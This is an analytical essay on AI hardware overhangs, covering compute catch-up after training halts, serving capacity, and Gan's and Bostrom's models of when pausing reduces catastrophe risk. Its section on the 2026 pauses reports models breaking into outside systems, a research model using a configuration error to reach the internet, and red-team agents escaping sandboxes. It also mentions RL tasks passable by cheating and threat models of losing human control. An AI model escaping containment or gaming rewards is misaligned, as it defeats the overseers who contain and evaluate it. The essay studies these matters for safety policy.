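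Researchers' compute needs are growing too. The number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute, and hardware capacity rose about 2.1-fold a year across all the innovations. If these trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. A cap that hardly affects research at first could therefore slow it considerably a few years later, unless researchers adapt.

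The five-year ban in the earlier example is far looser than either of Barnett's caps, so research on algorithms would continue almost untouched. After two years at the current threefold rate, developers would need only a ninth of the compute for a given result. A much stricter cap might halve the pace, so that each threefold improvement took two years instead of one, and the gain would then be threefold. (Losing half of the innovations need not halve the pace, since some matter far more than others.)

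Neither of Stein-Perlman's models quite describes a capped period like this. Algorithms keep improving during the cap, so only the progress that comes from scale falls behind and could catch up afterward.

If a cap applied only to the largest training runs, the first large run after it ended might disappoint, because developers would have several years' worth of methods that nobody had tried at full scale. Testing them one after another would take time, and more money couldn't easily speed it up. The most likely outcome is a partial catch-up over a year or more. Training compute would probably recover sooner than developers' skill at using it.

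### The training pauses of 2026

Two companies halted some of their own training in 2026 for safety reasons, after their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Nobody designed the pauses as experiments, but they are the closest thing to a direct test so far.

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In RL, a model tries things and learns from a reward for success. OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after introducing stricter security requirements, but still held back some smaller experimental runs.

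OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six days after the restart, but the delayed run was for later versions of the model, so the release wasn't a sudden recovery.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, and some of them reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed RL training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had also barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

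Anthropic had already slowed down once, in April. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff were producing RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, faster than the company could check them. Anthropic froze all changes to the environments in use for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as tasks that didn't work or that a model could pass by cheating, and brought those back only after repairs.

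After the incidents that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in the summer, Anthropic paused the higher-risk environments for its unreleased models. During the pause, which lasted several weeks, it built a system to block escape attempts. By the end of August, most of the RL training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending human review or a better version of the blocking system.

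None of these pauses was long enough to distinguish the two models. If the world's computing capacity doubles every 18 months, as Astral Codex Ten estimated, it grows by just under 2% in two weeks. At the threefold yearly rate, algorithms improve by about 4% in that time. A developer that fell behind on both and then fully caught up would have recovered about 6% in effective compute, which is far too little to see in a benchmark score. The pauses were also partial, so some of that progress continued. Outsiders would need the original and actual schedules of OpenAI's largest run to measure any catch-up in it, and the company's announcements include neither.

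The pauses are more informative about how a halt ends. Neither company returned to full speed at once. OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one by one before letting them resume, and was still moving many of them to more secure systems when it announced the first pause. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it checks. This gradual return looks more like the guidelines on DNA research than the end of the five-year ban. But the companies chose when to stop, and they fixed the faults that worried them before restarting. A government that abandoned a treaty because it suspected a rival of cheating would have much less reason to go slowly.

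Anthropic's freeze in April also suggests that a halt can improve some of the inputs. If a tenth of the training tasks were faulty, repairing them may have made later training more productive. The company may have recovered part of the month it lost this way, though nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much.

### What would settle the question

A good test would need a halt of at least a year to the largest training runs, with chip production and small experiments continuing as before. Somebody would have to publish a forecast of training compute and capability before the halt began, and the halt would have to end all at once. In the two-year example, developers at level 3 a year after the restart would have caught up completely, while those at level 1 would have resumed progress at the old rate.

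Observers would also need to track training compute separately from capability. If compute quickly returned to its forecast level but capability didn't, developers would have had enough money and chips, so the lost experience would be holding them back. If compute also fell short, the halt had probably weakened investment or the supply of chips.

The 2026 pauses produced no such record, because each company made its own decisions about what to stop, when to restart and how much to publish. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, calls for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). He wants this for safety, but it would also give researchers known dates and figures to compare.

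A developer could test part of the question without a halt. It could give two teams the same chips and published methods, then have one train models at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP while the other went straight from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. If the second team's final model were nearly as good and took no longer to get working, that would be strong evidence that developers can skip the intermediate sizes. Nobody on either team could have already worked on larger models, which might be the hardest condition for a leading company to meet. The experiment couldn't show whether investors and researchers would return after several years away.

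## How large is the gap at present?

The size of any jump after a halt depends partly on how much potential was unused when the halt began. At the end of 2025, the leading developers had enough hardware for training runs about four to ten times larger than the largest known one, but only if they took that hardware away from their customers and researchers. The hardware for one large training run could then run at most a few hundred thousand copies of the finished model. Nobody has a good estimate of how much capability is unused in existing models.

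### How much larger a training run could be

To estimate the largest possible training run, multiply the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they reach in practice, and by the length of the run. Analysts often count chips in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Suppose a developer has a million H100s, gets 35% of their theoretical speed and trains for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds:

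10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The largest known training run was for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A million H100s could do a run six times as large.

Real developers had between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, including rented chips, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation for each developer.

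| Developer | H100-equivalents | Largest 100-day run (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 5.3 × 10²⁷ | 10.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 4.8 × 10²⁷ | 9.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 7.2 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 6.0 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 |

The chip counts are uncertain. OpenAI plausibly has between 1.25 and 2.19 million chips, which would make its multiple between 7.6 and 13. Google DeepMind's range is wider because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and products such as search.

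OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a tenfold gap equals about 20 months of growth. A tenfold gap is much smaller than the hundredfold increase that Jones thought the big technology companies could afford in 2020, and smaller than the 32-fold gap at the end of the five-year ban.

The figures for Grok 4 and for the chips are both old. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have about four times as much computing power at the end of 2026 as a year earlier. OpenAI could then do a training run about 42 times the size of Grok 4's. But developers have probably trained larger models since Grok 4. There seems to be no public estimate for the leading closed models of 2026, and Epoch AI has had only limited data on such models since early 2025. Until then, the largest runs were growing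 four- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gap is still about tenfold if they kept that pace, and over fortyfold if they stopped growing.

A developer's chips are also spread across many sites, and training one model across several sites is harder than training it at one. This matters less than it used to, because the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post about the limits of scaling, calculates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in 2026. Those chips alone would be enough to train a model with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Grok 4's compute.

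### Why developers train below their limit

The table assumes that a developer uses every chip it has for one run. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training, and the other half to serve its roughly one billion users. With the research half, it could have done a run of about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times the size of Grok 4's. That run would have stopped all its other research, and Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models.

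A company may also decide that a larger run isn't worth doing. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 in 2025 than it had used for GPT-4.5, even though it had far more hardware by then. A bigger model costs more every time somebody uses it, and with a billion users that soon matters more than the cost of training. The same chips may produce a better product if researchers use them to test ideas or to give a smaller model more reinforcement learning. A developer also often loses little by waiting. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, the rate Barnett cites, a developer who waits a year can get the same model for a third of the compute.

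This part of the gap exists because developers have judged that other uses of the chips are worth more than a much larger training run. It doesn't come from a ban, or from executives failing to see what scale can do, which was Jones's explanation in 2020. Developers could change their judgement within a week if one of them found that a much larger run produced a much better model. The others would then have the hardware to follow within months.

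### How many copies could run

The running overhang depends on how many copies of a new model a developer could operate as soon as it finished training. Generating a token takes about two operations for each parameter in use, one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about six, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. By this simple calculation, the same hardware can generate about three tokens in the time it takes to train on one.

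If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, the same hardware could generate about 45 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or 5.2 million a second. At ten tokens a second each, that would be enough to run about 520,000 AI workers. Ten tokens is about seven words, so each would write faster than any human typist. Because they would also work nights and weekends, together they would work as many hours as about 2.2 million people with 40-hour weeks.

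In this calculation, the number of copies the developer can run depends on how many tokens it trained on and how quickly, not on the size of the model. A model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as much compute to run, but the developer also needed ten times the hardware to train it in 100 days. If training had taken 200 days, the developer would have needed only half the hardware and could run only half as many copies.

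The figure of 520,000 is an upper bound for that hardware, mainly because memory access slows generation. A chip can process a long text all at once in training, but it generates text one token at a time and must fetch the model's parameters from memory at each step. Operators spread each fetch across hundreds of users by serving them together, but the chip also has to fetch a separate record of each user's text so far, and its arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

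Sevilla worked this out for Kimi K2.6, a leading open model with a trillion parameters, and then calibrated the result against 111 test runs of its predecessor. The chips achieved about 65% of their theoretical speed at arithmetic but only 30% at moving data. Input length mattered even more. All the world's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could have generated about 20 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000. Many agents work through long files and keep track of what they have done, so their requests are closer to the longer kind.

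Reading takes compute too. If a worker has to read eight tokens for each one it writes, the hardware must process nine tokens instead of one, and the estimate of 520,000 workers falls to about 58,000. A system can avoid some of this processing by storing what it has already read, but that takes more memory. For work on long documents, 520,000 could easily be too high by a factor of ten or more.

However, a developer usually has much more hardware than it used for the training run. If the run took up a tenth of its chips, the whole fleet could run ten times as many copies as the training chips alone. One way operators get around the memory problem is to have a small, fast model predict the next few tokens and the large model check them all in one step. Sevilla estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Newer hardware is also better suited to running models. A summary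 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The running overhang may therefore be growing faster than a count of operations suggests.

Based on Sevilla's totals, about 40% of the world's AI computing power could run between 50 million and 2 billion copies of Kimi K2.6 at ten tokens a second each. Kimi K2.6 can't replace a human worker, and a model that could might need far more computing power. But hardware would have to become much scarcer before it limited the first such model to a small number of copies.

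### What reinforcement learning changes

The calculation above is for a model trained only to predict text. Developers now spend a growing part of their training compute on reinforcement learning, where the model learns by trial and error. This raises the number of copies in one way and lowers it in another.

Reinforcement learning adds to the training compute without making the model any larger. Suppose a developer spends as much compute on reinforcement learning as on training with the 15 trillion tokens of text, and still wants to finish in 100 days. The developer needs twice the hardware, which could afterwards generate 10.4 million tokens a second, enough for about a million workers at the earlier rate of about 10 tokens a second each.

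But reinforcement learning also teaches models to write out long chains of reasoning before they act. If a worker now needs five times as many tokens to do the same job, the number of workers falls from about a million to about 208,000. Both factors are invented, and the second varies greatly between tasks.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the rule that hardware can generate three tokens in the time it takes to train on one, because the model has to generate its attempts during training, and this is as slow as any other generation. In the extreme case, where nearly all the training time is spent generating attempts, the hardware will produce only about as many tokens in the 100 days after training as it did in the 100 days of training. However, the developer would know fairly precisely how many tokens its hardware could generate, since it would have been running the model at full speed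 for months.

### Capability that people haven't drawn out

The elicitation gap has no unit as convenient as FLOP. Researchers can measure part of it by comparing one model's test scores with and without better tools or more time to reason. This comparison covers only the improvements that somebody has already found, so it misses the undiscovered ones that could cause a surprise.

The software around a model makes a large difference to what it can do. Second Thoughts describes how a model that can only answer questions or summarise documents on its own can write software and prepare presentations inside an "agent harness", a program that breaks a large project into tasks the model can handle. Changes to how a model is run can also make it worse. When Anthropic tried to free up computing capacity in early 2026, it accidentally made Claude Code, its coding agent, noticeably worse at least three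 times, and one of these faults lasted for more than a month. A company that can lose capability by mistake in how it runs a model has probably also left some undiscovered, but these examples don't show how much.

Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks the unused potential is very large. He told Reed (2026) that "we're in a massive product overhang" and that people would keep getting more out of AI for ten years even if developers trained nothing new. Reed asked what measurement made him so confident, given that the effect wasn't yet visible in growth statistics. Irving cited the wide use of coding agents and his own steady improvement at using models. This is informed opinion from someone who has tested many models, but it isn't a measurement, and it is mostly about how useful today's AI could become in the economy. If millions of users kept learning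 to get more out of today's AI for a decade, the gap in use would be large, but it would close gradually rather than in a sudden jump.

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, the two that led its index of general capability. The gap between the models' capability and their usefulness may be wide, in which case better tools would help the same models pass. Or the models may lack something that benchmark scores don't measure, in which case they have less hidden capability than the scores suggest. Somebody would have to keep the models fixed and improve everything around them to find out which explanation is right.

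Much of the elicitation gap can also close only as fast as companies add hardware, because longer reasoning and agents that work for hours use far more tokens than a short answer. Sevilla estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple do, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The Blackwell chips of late 2025 could supply only 500 million a second for the longest requests, so in the worst case, these engineers alone would need eight times what those chips could supply.

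### A measurement from chess

Computer chess is one of the few areas where someone has tried to measure how much better software could use old hardware. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) found that a modern program, Stockfish 8, could play at Kasparov's level on a computer as slow as a 100 MHz 486, an ordinary desktop chip from 1994. Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 on the hardware of 2020, and Hippke's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, reports that it still reached about 3,000 on a desktop computer from 1997. Hippke put the overhang in chess at about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

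The chess result is now mainly of historical interest. It shows that a cheap computer can exist for years before anyone writes the program that would make the most of it. The gap in chess could be even larger, since a better program than Stockfish may exist. But much of the gain came from tricks that work only in chess, such as quicker ways to represent the board. Programmers developed Stockfish on modern machines, so they might not have found it in 1994 even if they had tried. Hippke also found that chess programs based on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, lose more strength on slow hardware than traditional ones do. Hippke expected future algorithms to make similarly better use of today's hardware, but chess is weak evidence for a factor of 1,000 in language models.

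### Shortages in 2026

AI hardware became more expensive to rent in 2026, which would be unlikely if a lot of it were standing idle. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that the rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by about 30% since November, as customers who couldn't get newer chips turned to older ones. Amazon had nearly run out of capacity on one of its own AI chips, and customers had already reserved much of a version due the following year. In late 2025, investors had worried that AI companies were spending too much, but by April the companies were telling Albergotti that they feared they had bought too little compute (*The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, 2026).

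More money can't quickly fix this. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing, because new factories take years to build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) suggests that high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to each AI chip, was perhaps the tightest limit in late 2025. Three companies make most of it, and by the spring they had already sold most of their 2026 supply. Each chip also draws about 1,000 watts, so a company without a grid connection has to leave its chips in storage.

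Second Thoughts uses facts like these to argue that an overhang has turned into a shortage. Before ChatGPT, it argues, the economy as a whole had an overhang that included factories making gaming chips, a vast amount of digital text ready for training, and office work that people already did on computers. AI companies have been using up this potential since 2022, and the factories have less and less other production left to convert. One analyst expected AI to take more than half of the world's main type of computer memory in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Growth has also slowed, which fits this account. According to Epoch AI, new computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since.

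This argument about how fast the chip supply can grow is persuasive. It is good news for anyone who fears a sudden jump, because a developer that decided to scale up a hundredfold couldn't buy the hardware at any price.

The training overhang may remain despite a chip shortage, because it depends on what a developer could do with its existing chips, and those now serving customers could soon be used for training instead. The running overhang also persists, since a developer can replace an old model with a better one on the same hardware.

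The shortage may also be less general than prices suggest. Sevilla estimates that demand is growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold. But the starting levels are uncertain, and the Blackwell chips of late 2025 could have handled all the world's requests if they were short or medium-length. The rapid growth has been in long, compute-heavy work by agents. Second Thoughts notes that some software engineers use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user might in a year.

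### Hardware that customers are using

Customer demand affects the gap in two ways. It keeps chips busy, which leaves little idle capacity for a surprise training run. It also finances the chips, since developers couldn't have bought millions of H100-equivalents for research alone. Each data centre they open to serve customers adds to the hardware they could divert in an emergency or a race.

Diverting the compute that serves customers would be expensive, but a large company could afford it. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If about half of that still goes on serving customers, diverting all of that half for 100 days would mean paying nearly $7 billion for hardware that earned nothing. The company would also lose revenue, and many customers would move to a competitor and might never return. No company would do this for a modest improvement,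 but one might if it believed it was months from automating its own research. A government might also accept these losses if it believed a rival was that close.

Some of the chips that serve customers would be awkward to use for a single large training run, because they are often in smaller clusters without the fast connections it needs. Reinforcement learning depends less on these connections, because developers can run the model's attempts at many sites and send back only the results. As developers shift their training towards reinforcement learning, the chips that serve customers become easier to divert.

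The AI developer doesn't always make the decision. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, while five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A long contract limits what an owner can do with its chips, but large amounts of hardware can move to a new user quickly. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. At the same utilisation as before, the site could complete a run nearly twice the size of Grok 4's in 100 days.

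In a crisis, a government could in principle divert much more compute. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI thinks around 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. If the running chips are divided in the same way, those in the United States could do about 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, or 70 times Grok 4's training run. Those in China could do about ten times Grok 4's run, which is roughly what OpenAI could do alone. No real project would reach these ceilings, since the chips belong to many owners and do work that people depend on.

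The room for one company to pull ahead is shrinking. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow no faster than chip production. A sudden increase in training compute would then have to come almost entirely from compute they had been using to serve customers.

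## Is a late, fast advance more dangerous than an early, slow one?

Suppose developers are eight months from a dangerous level of AI if they advance steadily. They could instead halt for six months while chips accumulate, then use the extra hardware to make the same progress in two. Both paths reach the same capability on the same day. People who worry about overhangs expect the second path to be more dangerous. They are right if the risk added by speed outweighs any benefit of the halt.

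### How monthly risks add up

Researchers who model this question treat catastrophe as a hazard, which is the chance per month that it happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. The hazards of successive months add up to a cumulative hazard, H. The probability of a catastrophe at some point is then

P = 1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. H and the probability are nearly equal when the risk is small, but they diverge as it grows. An H of 1.39 gives a probability of 75%, and doubling H to 2.77 raises the probability only to 94%.

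Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes two kinds of risk that can contribute to the total risk. State hazard accumulates for as long as a system of a given capability exists, because a model in use has new chances every month to act against its developers' wishes. Step hazard comes from advancing to a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet. Slower progress increases state hazard because it means more months at each level of capability. Its effect on step hazard depends on how speed changes the danger of each advance.

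### When speed itself adds risk

Suppose developers cross a fixed interval of capability in T months, at a steady speed of 1/T. Let the monthly step hazard be a constant, c, times speed to the power p. The total step hazard is the number of months times the hazard in each:

T × c × (1/T)^p = c·T^(1−p).

If p = 1, the total hazard is c however long the crossing takes. Going four times as fast makes each month four times as dangerous, but there are only a quarter as many months. If p = 2, the same speedup makes each month 16 times as dangerous, so crossing in two months carries four times the total hazard of crossing in eight.

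| p | Monthly step hazard at four times the speed | Total over two months, compared with eight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 times | Half |
| 1 | 4 times | Same |
| 1.5 | 8 times | Double |
| 2 | 16 times | Four times |

If the slow crossing has a cumulative step hazard of 0.05 (a 5% risk), the fast one at p = 2 has a hazard of 0.2 (an 18% risk).

The overhang argument therefore holds only if p is greater than 1. At p = 1, the two paths in the opening example have the same step hazard, and the path with the halt may well be safer overall. Its developers spend six of the eight months with the weakest system, while those on the steady path spend most of that time with more dangerous systems. Safety researchers also get longer to prepare, because the average advance comes in month seven instead of month four.

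Even when p is greater than 1, the slowest path isn't the safest. If state hazard is a constant h per month and p = 2, the cumulative hazard is

H = hT + c/T,

which is lowest when T = √(c/h). With h = 0.01 and c = 0.64, the safest crossing takes eight months and has a 15% risk. Crossing in two months has a 29% risk because of the speed, and crossing in 32 months has the same risk because of the long exposure.

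*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about technology in general. If some risky technology already exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. According to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper, doing risky experiments sooner doesn't change the cumulative risk they cause. But if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth adds risk, and there can be a limit on how fast growth can safely be. That limit stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

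The second part of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for growth applies less well to a sudden advance in AI. They expect richer societies to give up more consumption for safety, so faster growth brings a low-risk period sooner. An earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) concluded that acceleration typically raises total risk only if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration contributes to the risk directly. Both exceptions are plausible after a halt. A legislature can spend more on safety as a country gets richer over decades, but it can hardly do so during two months of rapid AI progress.

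### A pause that teaches nothing

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction between state and step hazard to a single AI developer during the takeoff period, when AI goes from automating AI engineering to surpassing top human experts. In the paper, this period takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75% risk of an irreversible loss of human control. State and step hazard contribute equally to that risk, and three quarters of it falls in the last three months.

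As in Gan's model of a pause between two countries, compute doubles every six months and research speed grows with its square root. After a year's pause, the developer therefore has four times the compute, and it resumes at twice the speed if it devotes the same share of compute to capability research. If it pauses at the very beginning, it finishes only 5.2 months late, because work that would have taken 18 months without the pause now takes about 11. This catch-up is an assumption of the model, and real developers might not achieve it.

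To see what speed alone does, Gan considers the case where safety research achieves nothing. The pause then changes the cumulative hazard by

ΔH = (length of pause × state hazard of the paused system) − (state hazard avoided afterwards).

The first term is the exposure while waiting. For the second, Gan multiplies the state hazard at each later level of capability by the time the developer saves there, then adds the results. After a 12-month pause at the start, the share of time saved at a level is 1/(2^(t/12) + 1), where t is the month in which a developer that never paused would have reached it. The share is a half at the start and falls to about a quarter by month 18, because the developer that never paused would also have had more compute by then.

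Waiting adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because the first system is not very dangerous. Going faster afterwards subtracts 0.201, mostly by shortening exposure to much more dangerous systems. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%, even though nobody has learned anything.

The later the developer pauses, the more dangerous the system it holds during the pause. The two terms are equal for a pause that starts in month 12.8, and any later pause raises the risk.

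Slowing down throughout has a different effect from pausing early. Gan also simulates a rule that cuts the share of compute the developer uses for research from 50% to 7.7%, so that the takeoff period lasts 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones.

In this scenario, the sprint after an early pause makes people safer, contrary to the overhang argument. But Gan assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed (p = 1), and acknowledges that a faster catch-up could add risk if the hazard rises more steeply than that.

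Gan doesn't calculate such a case, but his formulas allow it. Suppose p = 2 and the risk at full speed is still 75%. The sprint after an early 12-month pause adds about 0.29 of step hazard, which is more than the 0.201 of state hazard it avoids. The pause raises the risk to about 78% instead of lowering it to 70%. It would reduce risk only if p were below roughly 1.6. So even if nobody learns anything during a pause, it can still reduce risk when step hazard rises moderately steeply with speed, because it also shortens people's exposure to the worst systems.

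### Spending the accumulated compute on safety

A developer that has paused doesn't have to advance faster afterwards. After a year, its compute has quadrupled, so an eighth of the total is as much as half was before the pause. It can spend that eighth on capability research and reach every later level at its original speed, exactly a year late. Gan calls this a replay. The developer can use the remaining seven eighths for safety research, customers or both.

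This answers much of the overhang worry. Idle hardware is dangerous to the extent that somebody uses it to go faster, and here the developer crosses each level only as fast as it would have without the pause. The accumulated chips therefore don't increase the step hazard, whatever the value of p.

Gan's safest version of the policy uses all the spare compute for safety. The developer does only safety research for the first 12 months, then uses 12.5% of its compute for capability research and 87.5% for safety for the next 18 months. The benefit depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In the scenario, a month of safety research at the developer's usual 5% of compute removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and using 20 times as much compute makes researchers learn only about 2.7 times as fast.

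If safety research is as productive as in the main scenario, the policy leaves a 2% total risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. The policy can keep the monthly hazard within a ceiling of 0.049 until the end of the takeoff period only if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the main scenario. At 69%, the total risk is 8%. Below 57%, no policy can stay within the ceiling and finish at most a year late.

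These percentages depend on the inputs, which Gan describes as judgements rather than estimates. The 75% starting risk comes from a worked example by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, and Gan derived the productivity of safety research from the same example. The group judged that a system of outside assessors and government limits would reduce the risk to about 40%, and Gan calculated how productive research would have to be for a 12-month pause to do the same. Other people give much lower starting risks. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5–10%.

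Most of the benefit also depends on old safety research still working on new systems. By the end of the replay, safety research must have cut the hazard more than a hundredfold, and over 40% of that protection comes from research on the first, weakest system. When Gan assumes instead that half of all safety knowledge stops working as capability rises, the policy requires more productive research than in the main scenario.

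Customers get nothing for the first 30 months under this policy. Gan counts that as a loss of 13% of the value of services over five years, but compute in the model keeps doubling even without revenue. In reality, customers pay for much of the hardware, and a developer without revenue for two and a half years would struggle to buy chips unless a government paid for them. In a milder, more realistic version, seven and a half months of learning are followed by a replay that leaves 39% of compute for customers. If safety research is as productive as in the main scenario, this reduces the value of services over five years by only 4.1%, and the remaining risk is again about 8%.

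The larger problem is that a developer in a race has a strong reason to move fast. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three competing companies finish the takeoff period in 18 months, while the rule that is best for them jointly stretches it to 69 months and reduces the risk from 75% to 4.1%. Each company bears only part of the danger it creates and gains more of the market by arriving early. If just one company slows down, its rivals slow down too, but by less. So the replay shows what a disciplined developer could do with an overhang, but several developers coming out of a halt together would probably behave more like the three competing companies.

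### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts a danger that Gan leaves out. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom compares building it to risky heart surgery. A patient who delays the operation may get a better surgeon but could die while waiting. Ordinary mortality is therefore an existing state hazard that successful AI would largely remove.

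He considers only the interests of people alive today. Suppose they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have 1,400 years if it kept their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises their life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people would gain only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk is 33%.

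This compares launching now with never launching. If safety research reduces the risk each year, waiting may be better. The table shows some optimal waiting times from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
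| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. The best wait is also short when progress is very fast, since the risk soon becomes low. When the initial risk is high, the best wait is longest at intermediate rates of progress.

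Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can only study weaker systems and guess at the final design, but afterwards they can examine the real system and use it to help with their work. He expects a burst of very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, perhaps another year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many versions of this model, the best plan, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

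The plan has some appeal for people who worry about overhangs. If developers reach AGI sooner, less hardware will have accumulated, and a short pause adds little to it. At Gan's rate of growth, compute would increase by about 40% in three months and fourfold in a year.

Bostrom lists an overhang among the ways that a pause could backfire, for much the same reasons as supporters of steady scaling. In the extreme case, he warns, the pause lasts until a dangerous system can run on consumer hardware and nobody can govern it. Apart from that case, his warning depends on the same assumption as the opening example, that the later advance is more dangerous because it is faster. He doesn't estimate how much more dangerous it would be.

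### Early or late in the takeoff period?

Gan and Bostrom seem to disagree about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a 12-month pause for safety research is the very beginning of the takeoff period. If a replay follows, the pause cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. An early pause protects people from all the hazard still to come, and they spend it with a relatively safe system. Near the end, the current system is so dangerous that even a productive month of research doesn't make up for another month of exposure.

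But Gan gets that answer by assuming that safety research is equally productive throughout and that old results keep working. When he lets the productivity of safety research triple over the takeoff period and half of the knowledge become obsolete, the best time to start the pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. The gain is small, and the best time is still far from the end. Only a larger burst of safety progress, of the kind Bostrom expects, would justify waiting until AGI exists.

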